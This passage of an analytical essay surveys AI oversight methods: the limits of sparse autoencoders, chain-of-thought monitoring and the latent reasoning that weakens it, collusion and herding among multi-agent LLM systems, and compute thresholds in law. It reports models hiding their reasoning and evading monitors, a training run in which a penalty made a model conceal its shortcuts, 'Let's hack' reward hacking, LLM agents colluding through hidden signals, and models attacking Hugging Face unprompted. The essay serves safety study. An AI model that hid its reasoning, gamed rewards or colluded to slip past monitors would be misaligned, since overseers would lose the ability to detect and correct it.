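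The argument is a good reason to try the method on new systems, but even if little knowledge is relevant at once, the network may not store it as the directions that add together that a sparse autoencoder assumes. A component might also represent something people have no concept for. Supporters reply that networks trained on the same world may learn similar features, so researchers could translate unfamiliar features into those of an LLM they already understand. The comparison between Mamba and Pythia gives this some support, though both had learned from exactly the same text.

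A sparse autoencoder will also produce a small number of active features whether or not the network is organised that way, because it is trained to. Researchers therefore need an independent test of whether the features are real. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of success but did not find a satisfactory one.

### Doubts about the methods on transformers

A common substitute is to have an LLM describe a feature from the text that activates it most. A second LLM uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score. *DLM-Scope* used this procedure. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper that found, according to its title, that automated interpretability metrics "Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers". A network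 with random weights has learned nothing, so a good score on a new architecture doesn't by itself show that the autoencoder has found what the network learned.

Researchers also dispute how useful sparse autoencoders are. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that *DLM-Scope* cites, found that even simple methods steer LLMs better. Another 2025 paper it cites argues that autoencoders steer well if researchers choose the right features. The diffusion results mostly beat those from autoencoders on ordinary LLMs, but given AxBench's findings, that is a fairly low standard. A developer who only wants to steer a model or detect a known behaviour may do better with the averages and probes that Paulo and colleagues moved to RNNs, which are simpler and transferred just as easily. But those methods require someone to know what to look for, while an autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to test.

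The Mamba comparison shows how unreliable autoencoders can be. Two sets trained on the same model had an average best correlation of only 0.81, so inconsistency between autoencoders accounts for more of the Mamba comparison's shortfall from 1 than the change of architecture does. *Towards Universality* also warns that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between architectures. A feature for deceiving a supervisor could easily be one of these, since it might be active in very few of the texts that researchers collect.

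## Monitoring that relies on reasoning written in words

Since late 2024, the leading LLMs have been reasoning models, which write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer or act. A second LLM can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action or ask a person to review it. Unlike interpretability research, chain-of-thought monitoring doesn't require working out what a network's activations mean, but it works only if the network keeps writing its reasoning down.

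### Why a transformer has to write

A transformer computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results only from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. Once a result reaches the top, the model can do more work on it only by writing it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack.

Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes, so it has to write at least nine tokens to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. A real model would write far more, because a single token holds so little information.

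In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety argument on this limit. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They argued that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably require long planning. If a model can't do all that planning in its activations, it has to write some of it down. People can usually understand what it writes because it learned to write from human language.

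Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. This helps monitors too, but models could lose the habit.

The usual way of training reasoning models also helps, because developers reward only the final answer, which gives the model little reason to make its reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning while exploiting flaws in their tests. Korbak and colleagues did not claim that the written record is complete. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions take hardly any thought.

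### How well monitoring has worked

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Reading the reasoning has also helped investigators after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) reported that the models' chains of thought were one of the few sources from which investigators could piece together what had happened.

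Monitoring would be less useful if models could disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some reassurance in March 2026 by showing that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

That reassurance lasted six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol.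 Tomek Korbak, who had joined OpenAI after leading the 2025 paper, said monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning still worked reliably.

The tests did support the main argument of 2025. When Astra needed written reasoning to complete a task, it couldn't hide that reasoning. For example, a monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics always noticed when Astra was solving a maths problem on the side. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this proves less than OpenAI suggests, since someone plotting a revolution can write train times in a notebook without writing what they are for. The objection is fair, because a task may require notes without requiring any that reveal their purpose. The maths test doesn't cover that case, since the reasoning itself was what Astra was forbidden to do.

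### What the method assumes about form

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) is unusually open about the form of AI it assumes. Developers can rely on its method only if the most advanced AI systems "keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought".

- The model reasons in text that people can read. An architecture that carries reasoning forward as internal numbers would break this. A great deal of RL might too, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require the model to keep writing ordinary English.
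- The model needs the text to get its answer. This fails once a model can do the relevant reasoning in a single pass, since it can then leave out whatever it likes.
- Training doesn't reward reasoning for looking pleasant. Developers break this if they penalise bad thoughts or ask for short, tidy ones. They can also break it indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning as well.

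### How latent reasoning works

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it in words. Putting reasoning into words discards a lot of information. Before an LLM writes a token, its top layer holds a list of numbers. A list of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits, while choosing one token out of 100,000 passes on at most 17. Much of that room may hold nothing useful, but the gap is large enough to tempt developers.

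Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues published in 2024, skips the words:

1. The model reads the question and computes its list of numbers as usual.
2. Software feeds the whole list back in as the next input, without choosing a token.
3. The model repeats this for several rounds.
4. It then goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

A monitor can read the question and the answer, but not the steps in between. Coconut's training started with reasoning written in words and replaced it in stages with these internal steps. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn internal steps from correct answers alone, by starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones. The method did at least as well as earlier ones that needed the intermediate steps. If it works on large models, there may never be written reasoning to compare with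 the internal steps. So far, it has been tested only on small tasks, such as adding long numbers.

Recurrent depth, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues applied to a language model in 2025, is less drastic. The model still writes tokens, but it passes its activations through some of its layers several times before writing each token, which adds computation steps without adding weights. In the 1,000-step problem, the extra depth reduces how much the model has to write.

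| Steps of computation per token | Passes needed | Written tokens needed to carry results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

Looping therefore weakens monitoring gradually. A little looping leaves most hard reasoning in the text, but a model that loops enough can do that reasoning without writing it down.

### Does Astra use latent reasoning?

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it, and replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By the arithmetic above, doubling the depth roughly halves how much a model must write to solve a hard problem. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned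 about it?* that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. So a leading model reportedly uses a limited form of latent reasoning, but no leading developer is known to have released one that reasons entirely without words.

It is less clear why Astra became harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to greater intelligence, not to the architecture or any direct pressure on the chain of thought. Sify reported that the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also warned against blaming the loops, because nobody has publicly confirmed that they caused the decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline was too large for greater capability alone to explain. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could, without writing any reasoning, solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The post puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at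 five to nine minutes. Both the institute and the post acknowledge that some of the test questions may have leaked into Astra's training data.

In November, OpenAI published a fuller study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors. It found that better pre-training and some architecture changes both improve unwritten reasoning, and that RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki had said in September that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The pre-training result supports him, but the study also shows that architecture can matter.

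The result about pre-training is the more troubling of the two. Researchers measure pre-training by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token. An average penalty of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. The purpose of pre-training is to reduce that penalty, so a developer can't avoid this problem by leaving out an unusual component.

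### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make monitoring fail, even when the model's architecture and ability stay the same. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

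During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the signs in the solutions tracked the true number, every 100 shortcuts became 126, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

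In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

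This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for such control didn't exist yet.

### Can developers keep the form that monitoring needs?

The few companies that train the leading AI models decide whether those models reason in words, so they can try to ensure that advanced AI takes the form this monitoring assumes. Most people who made assumptions about the form of a technology in the past could not do this. The US military, for example, could not have kept the world on mainframes for the sake of its security kernels, because millions of customers were choosing their own computers.

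Developers have made only limited promises so far. OpenAI has reaffirmed a commitment not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the chains of thought of its most advanced models, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported, but that commitment concerns training and doesn't mention architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Any such red line was informal. Korbak and colleagues had only asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became unreadable. In Europe, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office under a code of practice, according to Constantin (2026),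 in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

The case for a firmer agreement is that a developer that holds back alone bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. If looping made a model 20 per cent cheaper to run, a company that refused to use it would lose customers to its rivals. If all the companies refused, customers would pay somewhat more, but no company would fall behind. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

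Nobody has published an estimate of what developers would give up by abstaining from models that reason mainly in internal numbers. Kahn describes recurrent depth as considerably more efficient, and Hashim notes that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Some alignment researchers expect models that reason this way to remain difficult to train, and to perform worse than ordinary transformers for as long as transformers keep improving with scale. If those researchers are right, developers have a good reason to make an agreement early, because they would give up little by abstaining now and much more once progress by other means slowed down.

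Enforcing it would be harder, because companies treat details of a model's architecture as trade secrets. The public learned about Astra's from an anonymous source. Outside testers could measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the UK institute had little time with Astra and couldn't finish testing it as an agent. Rumours are also a danger, because rivals who wrongly believe that OpenAI has given up readable reasoning may give it up themselves.

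Korbak and colleagues warned that an unconditional promise to protect the chain of thought in its current form might rule out useful training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a possible example, a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. If a model gives an unsafe answer half the time, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the next answer will be unsafe. If reading the reasoning lets the observer predict this correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

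The method requires no monitor during training, so it doesn't teach the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But it puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, so a strict version of OpenAI's promise would forbid it. A chain of thought can also predict an answer well without revealing why the model chose it. An agreement based on measured monitorability would allow such methods, though a ban on particular techniques would be simpler to check.

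Neither kind of agreement addresses better pre-training. Developers can avoid looping their models' layers and can hide the reasoning from graders, but they won't stop building more capable models.

### Is work on a short-lived method wasted?

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that this ability will last less than a year, and perhaps less than six months, if capability gains alone explain the decline and nobody finds a way to reverse it.

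A short useful life matters less for a method that is quick and easy to put into use. Digital spent nine years on its security kernel and cancelled it before selling it. A basic chain-of-thought monitor is an existing LLM with a set of instructions, and such monitors were catching real misbehaviour almost as soon as reasoning models appeared. Even two or three years of use would justify far more effort than that, especially if companies first let agents work for days without supervision during those years.

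Those years may not be the most dangerous, however. The progress that makes models capable of serious harm also reduces their need to write out their reasoning, so monitoring could stop working just when it is most needed. Much depends on whether the ability to complete long tasks grows faster than the ability to reason without writing. Astra's 30 minutes of unwritten maths is still short compared with the day-long software tasks that agents now complete, although the two figures measure different kinds of work. As long as a serious attack takes days of planning and a model can do only minutes of it silently, most of the planning has to be written out. Developers should track that gap, which they can do only by testing models with written reasoning turned off.

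The larger risk is that companies will keep relying on this kind of monitoring after it has stopped working. OpenAI uses evidence from Astra's chain of thought to argue that Astra is well aligned. That argument is weaker for a model that writes less and controls more of what it writes. Some of the work would still be useful without readable reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, and the internal system can alert staff who can stop a job. Those procedures could run on a model's actions or on signals from its activations. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't written. Like sparse autoencoders, this technique would need to be tested again on any new architecture, and it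 would be easier to check while models still write enough to compare with its results.

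## Safeguards for one model when many models act together

A chain-of-thought monitor usually reads the reasoning of one model, so it may miss a plan that several models carry out in pieces. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that most alignment methods, including RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, assume a single powerful system. That assumption would suit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, if one company built it as one agent. The company could test the agent, correct it and decide whether to release it. But general ability might first appear in a network of limited agents with many owners, and then nobody could test the whole network.

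### The patchwork hypothesis

Patchwork AGI is general ability that arises from many limited AI agents working together. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. An orchestrator agent has a search agent find market news and the company's filings, a document agent extract figures such as revenue and net income, and a coding agent analyse the trends. The orchestrator combines the results into a report that none of the four agents could have written alone.

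Their economic argument resembles Drexler's case for AI services. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. The researchers expect demand for cheaper models to produce countless specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Shared protocols already let agents find and use one another's tools. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

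The network might gain general ability gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better orchestrator. It might also include people, and it would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

Agents that each pass a safety test alone can fail it together. Suppose a cyberattack has four parts, and an agent passes a developer's safety test if it completes the attack in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. Each of four agents specialises in a different part, which it completes 95 per cent of the time, and it completes each of the other parts 30 per cent of the time. Alone, each agent succeeds in 0.95 × 0.3³, or about 2.6 per cent of attempts, so all four pass. If they divide the attack by speciality, they succeed in 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Even if each of the three handovers between them fails 10 per cent of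 the time, they succeed in about 59 per cent.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough. They propose four layers of safeguards, which should protect well if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules under which agents trade and share work | Controlled connections to the outside world, deposits, automatic halts |
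| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, individual alignment |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect harmful group behaviour as it happens | Human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for reconstructing incidents |
| Regulation | Add outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The market rules are the most unusual part. An agent would pay a deposit before taking a high-risk job, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee, because the clutter makes the database worse for everyone else. If transactions suddenly sped up, software could slow part of the market or pause all non-essential activity, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Every agent would have a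 cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, including agents that other agents had created.

These rules require a market separate from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Yet the agents are useful mainly because they can affect the outside world, and every connection to it is a possible way out. The paper calls for people to approve important outputs, but acknowledges that a capable group of agents could send more requests than anyone can check. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. The paper suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more. These safeguards seem feasible for a company that runs its own platform, but it is much harder to see who could impose them on agents that already deal with one another across the internet.

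A patchwork AGI would also be difficult to recognise, because it might emerge without a clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that teams complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange the most work, to see whether a stable cluster is forming. They would have to keep some of the measures secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below the limits.

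### Collusion and herding

Some of the evidence that groups of LLM agents can misbehave comes from simulated markets. In Cournot competition, a standard model in economics, companies choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which LLM agents, without being told to collude, learned to divide such a market between them and kept profits above the competitive level.

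A small example shows why they might. Two companies, A and B, make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. The price in dollars is 130 minus the total number of units they make.

| A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $50 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 45 | 30 | $55 | $2,025 | $1,350 |
| 30 | 30 | $70 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

If each company does the best it can against the other's output, both make 40 units. If both limit output to 30, buyers pay $20 more per unit and both companies earn more. A could then earn even more for one round by making 45, but B would probably respond, so in a repeated market both have a reason to keep output low. With two such products, they can get the same result by each selling only one, which earns each company $3,600, compared with $3,200 if they compete in both.

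Testing one agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Against a rival that always makes 40 units, the agent makes 40, and it serves its owner faithfully throughout. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure agentic alignment drift, in which agents that seem aligned in isolation come to collude through repeated contact.

Telling the agents not to collude may not help. *Agentic Microphysics* cites work on LLM collusion in which a ban in the agents' instructions could fail when collusion was profitable, whereas rules enforced from outside during the run could reduce it. In the example, collusion earns each company an extra $200 a round. If an overseer catches it a quarter of the time, a fine above $800 makes it unprofitable, while a written ban doesn't change the profits. The researchers advocate outside enforcement, so a test by another group would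 be valuable. Real markets also differ from these simulations because a new company can enter and undercut the others.

Groups can also go wrong when nobody gains from it. *Agentic Microphysics* cites experiments in which populations of LLM agents developed a shared bias that the agents did not show when tested alone. One way this can happen is through copying. Suppose agents take turns checking whether a piece of software is safe, and each sees the earlier verdicts. Each agent's own check is right 80 per cent of the time. If the first two agree, the next agent has good reason to side with them even when its own check disagrees, and so does every agent after it. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. Two agents are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so the group settles on the wrong answer in 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or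 one case in 17, however many agents join. If 101 agents judged independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in a billion cases.

To study what causes herding, Pierucci, Prandi and their colleagues built a small social network on which LLM agents read a shared news feed. They could vary an item's displayed like count and its position in the feed independently. This kind of experiment is useful because a platform's designers control both. In the software example, the designers could hide the verdicts until every agent had voted.

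### Is the patchwork still likely to come first?

Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis partly by noting that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Single agents now complete tasks that take a person more than a working day. No agent can yet do everything people do, so the hypothesis could still be right, but each improvement in single agents leaves fewer problems that only a patchwork of agents can solve.

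Falling prices may also weaken the economic argument. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. Suppose a general model charges $1 for a task and a specialist charges 20 cents. The specialist saves 80 cents. If both prices fall tenfold, it saves only 8 cents, which may not cover the cost of finding it, connecting to it and checking its work. A business with millions of such tasks would still want that saving, but many others would use the general model for everything. The paper, which also comes mostly from Google DeepMind, treats groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself.

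By contrast, *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that a system that routes tasks to specialists will learn far more efficiently than one general model. A general model minimises its average error over all tasks, so it has to compromise when they need different weights. If a model has a single weight, and one task needs it to be 0 while another needs it to be 10, the model may settle on 5 and do both badly. But a large network that can tell the tasks apart can use different weights for each. Some LLMs already contain separate "experts" and route each token to a few of them. The proof also assumes that tasks divide cleanly and that the router makes almost no mistakes, but in practice much of the difficulty of running a team of agents is in dividing the work and routing it correctly.

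The members of a group may also be too similar to form a market, since many teams consist of copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies should have fewer conflicts with one another, which helps them coordinate. A thousand copies working towards one goal would behave more like a single agent. Deposits and fines would do little to control them, because these work only on agents that try to protect their own balance. But methods for a single model would become more useful, since one correction to the model applies to every copy.

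The two arrangements will probably coexist. For example, a company may run its purchasing department on copies of one model, which negotiate with a supplier's agents built on another. The case for studying groups of agents doesn't depend on the patchwork hypothesis, because several fully general agents could collude just as limited ones can.

### Which single-model methods work in a group

Each agent in a group still needs the ordinary safeguards, because one bad member with enough access can do serious damage. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make individual alignment a condition of entering their market. But RLHF mostly teaches a model to satisfy the people it answers to, and the buyers in the Cournot example aren't among them.

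Interpretability has a similar limitation. A probe that detects deception would find nothing in the two companies' agents, because neither agent needs to deceive anyone. Chain-of-thought monitors have more to read when agents work together, because the agents often write messages to each other. But *Institutional AI* warns that agents can hide signals in prices, product descriptions or the timing of their actions.

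When many agents work together, shutting one down may not stop all of its work, because it may already have passed parts to others. The operator therefore needs a record of every task the agent delegated and a way to stop those tasks too.

Permissions designed for one model also work well for many if they cover combinations of agents. Suppose a records agent can read customer files but can't send email, and an email agent can send email but can't read the files. Each is safe alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can leak the files. Bell and LaPadula's rule against "writing down" (passing information to a less restricted level) was designed to prevent this kind of leak. Software can label the records agent's message as confidential and stop the email agent from sending it outside. Tomašev and colleagues cite a recent system, CaMeL, that enforces similar limits on where data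 can go even after an attacker has taken control of the model.

Of the safeguards designed for a single model, testing it alone before release loses the most value when many models act together. A developer can test teams of its own agents, but it can't test them with every other agent they may interact with.

### Laws that count one model's training

Some laws also assess each model separately. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, including the operations used to tune them later. Ten specialised models trained separately with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each would fall below both thresholds, although their combined 5 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU's. Running a thousand copies of a model does not increase its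 training total.

The thresholds can also miss powerful single models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published figures on how Anthropic trains its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models could be exceptions that used more, and guessed that they were.

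Better algorithms are one reason a model can do more with the same computation. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. At those rates, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 1.3 to 2.1 years. Models that stay under a fixed computation threshold can therefore become more capable every year.

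RL can also make a model much more capable without improving the underlying pre-trained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their losses are not directly comparable. Pachocki proposed that companies use pre-training loss to set common limits. Kaplan warned in response that limiting pre-training alone could push developers towards more RL, which has safety risks of its own.

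A trained model can do more if it has longer to reason or if more copies work on the problem. The AI researcher Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes in *AI #172*, recommends that companies' safety policies account for the computation a model uses when it runs, and that evaluators test the model at several levels of computation. The same advice would help in judging groups, since a team of fifty agents may beat one agent only because it uses fifty times the computation.

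The best argument for a threshold is that it works as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate the number of operations from its chips and the planned training time before the model exists. It can't run capability tests until there is a model, and the model may deliberately do badly on them. A threshold also spares most small developers the cost of compliance.

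Where to set the threshold depends on which mistakes cost more. Suppose companies release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and each thorough evaluation costs $1 million. A high threshold might select 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, at a cost of $50 million. A lower one might select 150 and catch all 20 for $150 million. If a missed model could do billions of dollars of damage, the lower threshold is well worth the extra $100 million. The European Commission can also designate models that fall below the EU's threshold.

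Anthropic has made a similar judgement. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left July's attack on Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold could burden smaller companies. He also said leading models use about a hundred times more compute than that. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some record-setting Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The concern about small companies is more reasonable, but a rule can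 exempt them by size.

Regulators could also count all of a company's computing instead of one model's training. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64 per cent on research into new capabilities and 19 per cent on serving customers. Such accounts would include reinforcement learning, experiments and running copies, which a limit on single training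 runs can miss, but they would not show how one company's agents interact with another's.

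## Safety work for AI that is not a language model

Audits of a company's computing power would reveal little if anyone could train a dangerous AI on a single gaming graphics card. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, expects this to become possible once somebody discovers a kind of learning system very different from an LLM. He is one of a small group of researchers betting against LLMs. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, expect future AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, have proposed other forms of AI, partly because they think these would be safer.

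### A learning system like the brain's

Byrnes expects what he calls brain-like AGI, a machine that invents things and carries out long projects by the same basic methods as a brain. It would not be a copy of anyone's brain, and it need not have human motives.

Byrnes's main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a single learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that starts with random connections. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome and has hardly changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but it evidently exists. Byrnes thinks LLMs lack it and will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

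In a comment on his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing and physics without a teacher. To do the same, the LLMs would need some way to keep good new ideas and discard bad ones. Byrnes expects that if they updated their weights with whatever seemed right, errors would build up until the whole system failed. He thinks that ideas have to be tested by whether they achieve something, and that LLMs have no lasting way to do this.

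He also points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) replied that the person starts with evolved eyesight and more than a decade of experience, and drives on roads that engineers have spent a century adapting to human drivers. These advantages explain much of the difference. The brain proves that a powerful learning algorithm is possible, but it doesn't rule out LLMs reaching the same abilities in another way.

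Byrnes expects human-level AI of this kind to need about a thousand times less training computation than the LLMs of 2022, so it would fall far below the computation thresholds in European and Californian law. He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. If so, safety researchers would have almost no time to experiment on that version. Both estimates depend on his views about what the brain computes, which many researchers don't share.

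### The learning part and the steering part

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the division of the brain that is central to Byrnes's work. One part learns from experience, much like a neural network that starts with random weights. Another part, mostly hardwired, supplies the rewards that determine what the first part learns to want. Byrnes locates this steering part mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It makes pain bad, for example, and makes eating good when a person is hungry.

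In an AI system, the steering part is the reward function, which may be only a few lines of code. AlphaZero, Silver's game-playing program, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swapped the signs, the same learning algorithm would become extremely good at losing games.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a new variety of actor-critic, model-based RL. Such an agent has a world model, which predicts what a plan will lead to, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. A standard rule for training the critic is

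new V = V + α × (r + V′ − V),

where V is the reward it expected before a step, r is the reward the step brought, V′ is what it expects from then on, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose the critic expected 10 from a plan. The first step brings 2, and the critic now expects only 4 more. With α at 0.5, its estimate for the starting point falls from 10 to 8.

The agent chooses its plans by the critic's estimates, so its goals can go wrong in two ways. The reward function may reward the wrong thing, as it did for the boat that circled in a lagoon. Or the critic's estimate may differ from the reward the agent would get for something it hasn't tried yet. Similarly, some people refuse an addictive drug because they judge it to be bad, even though it would feel rewarding. Normally the next reward corrects the critic, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself onto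 the internet or rewritten the reward function.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

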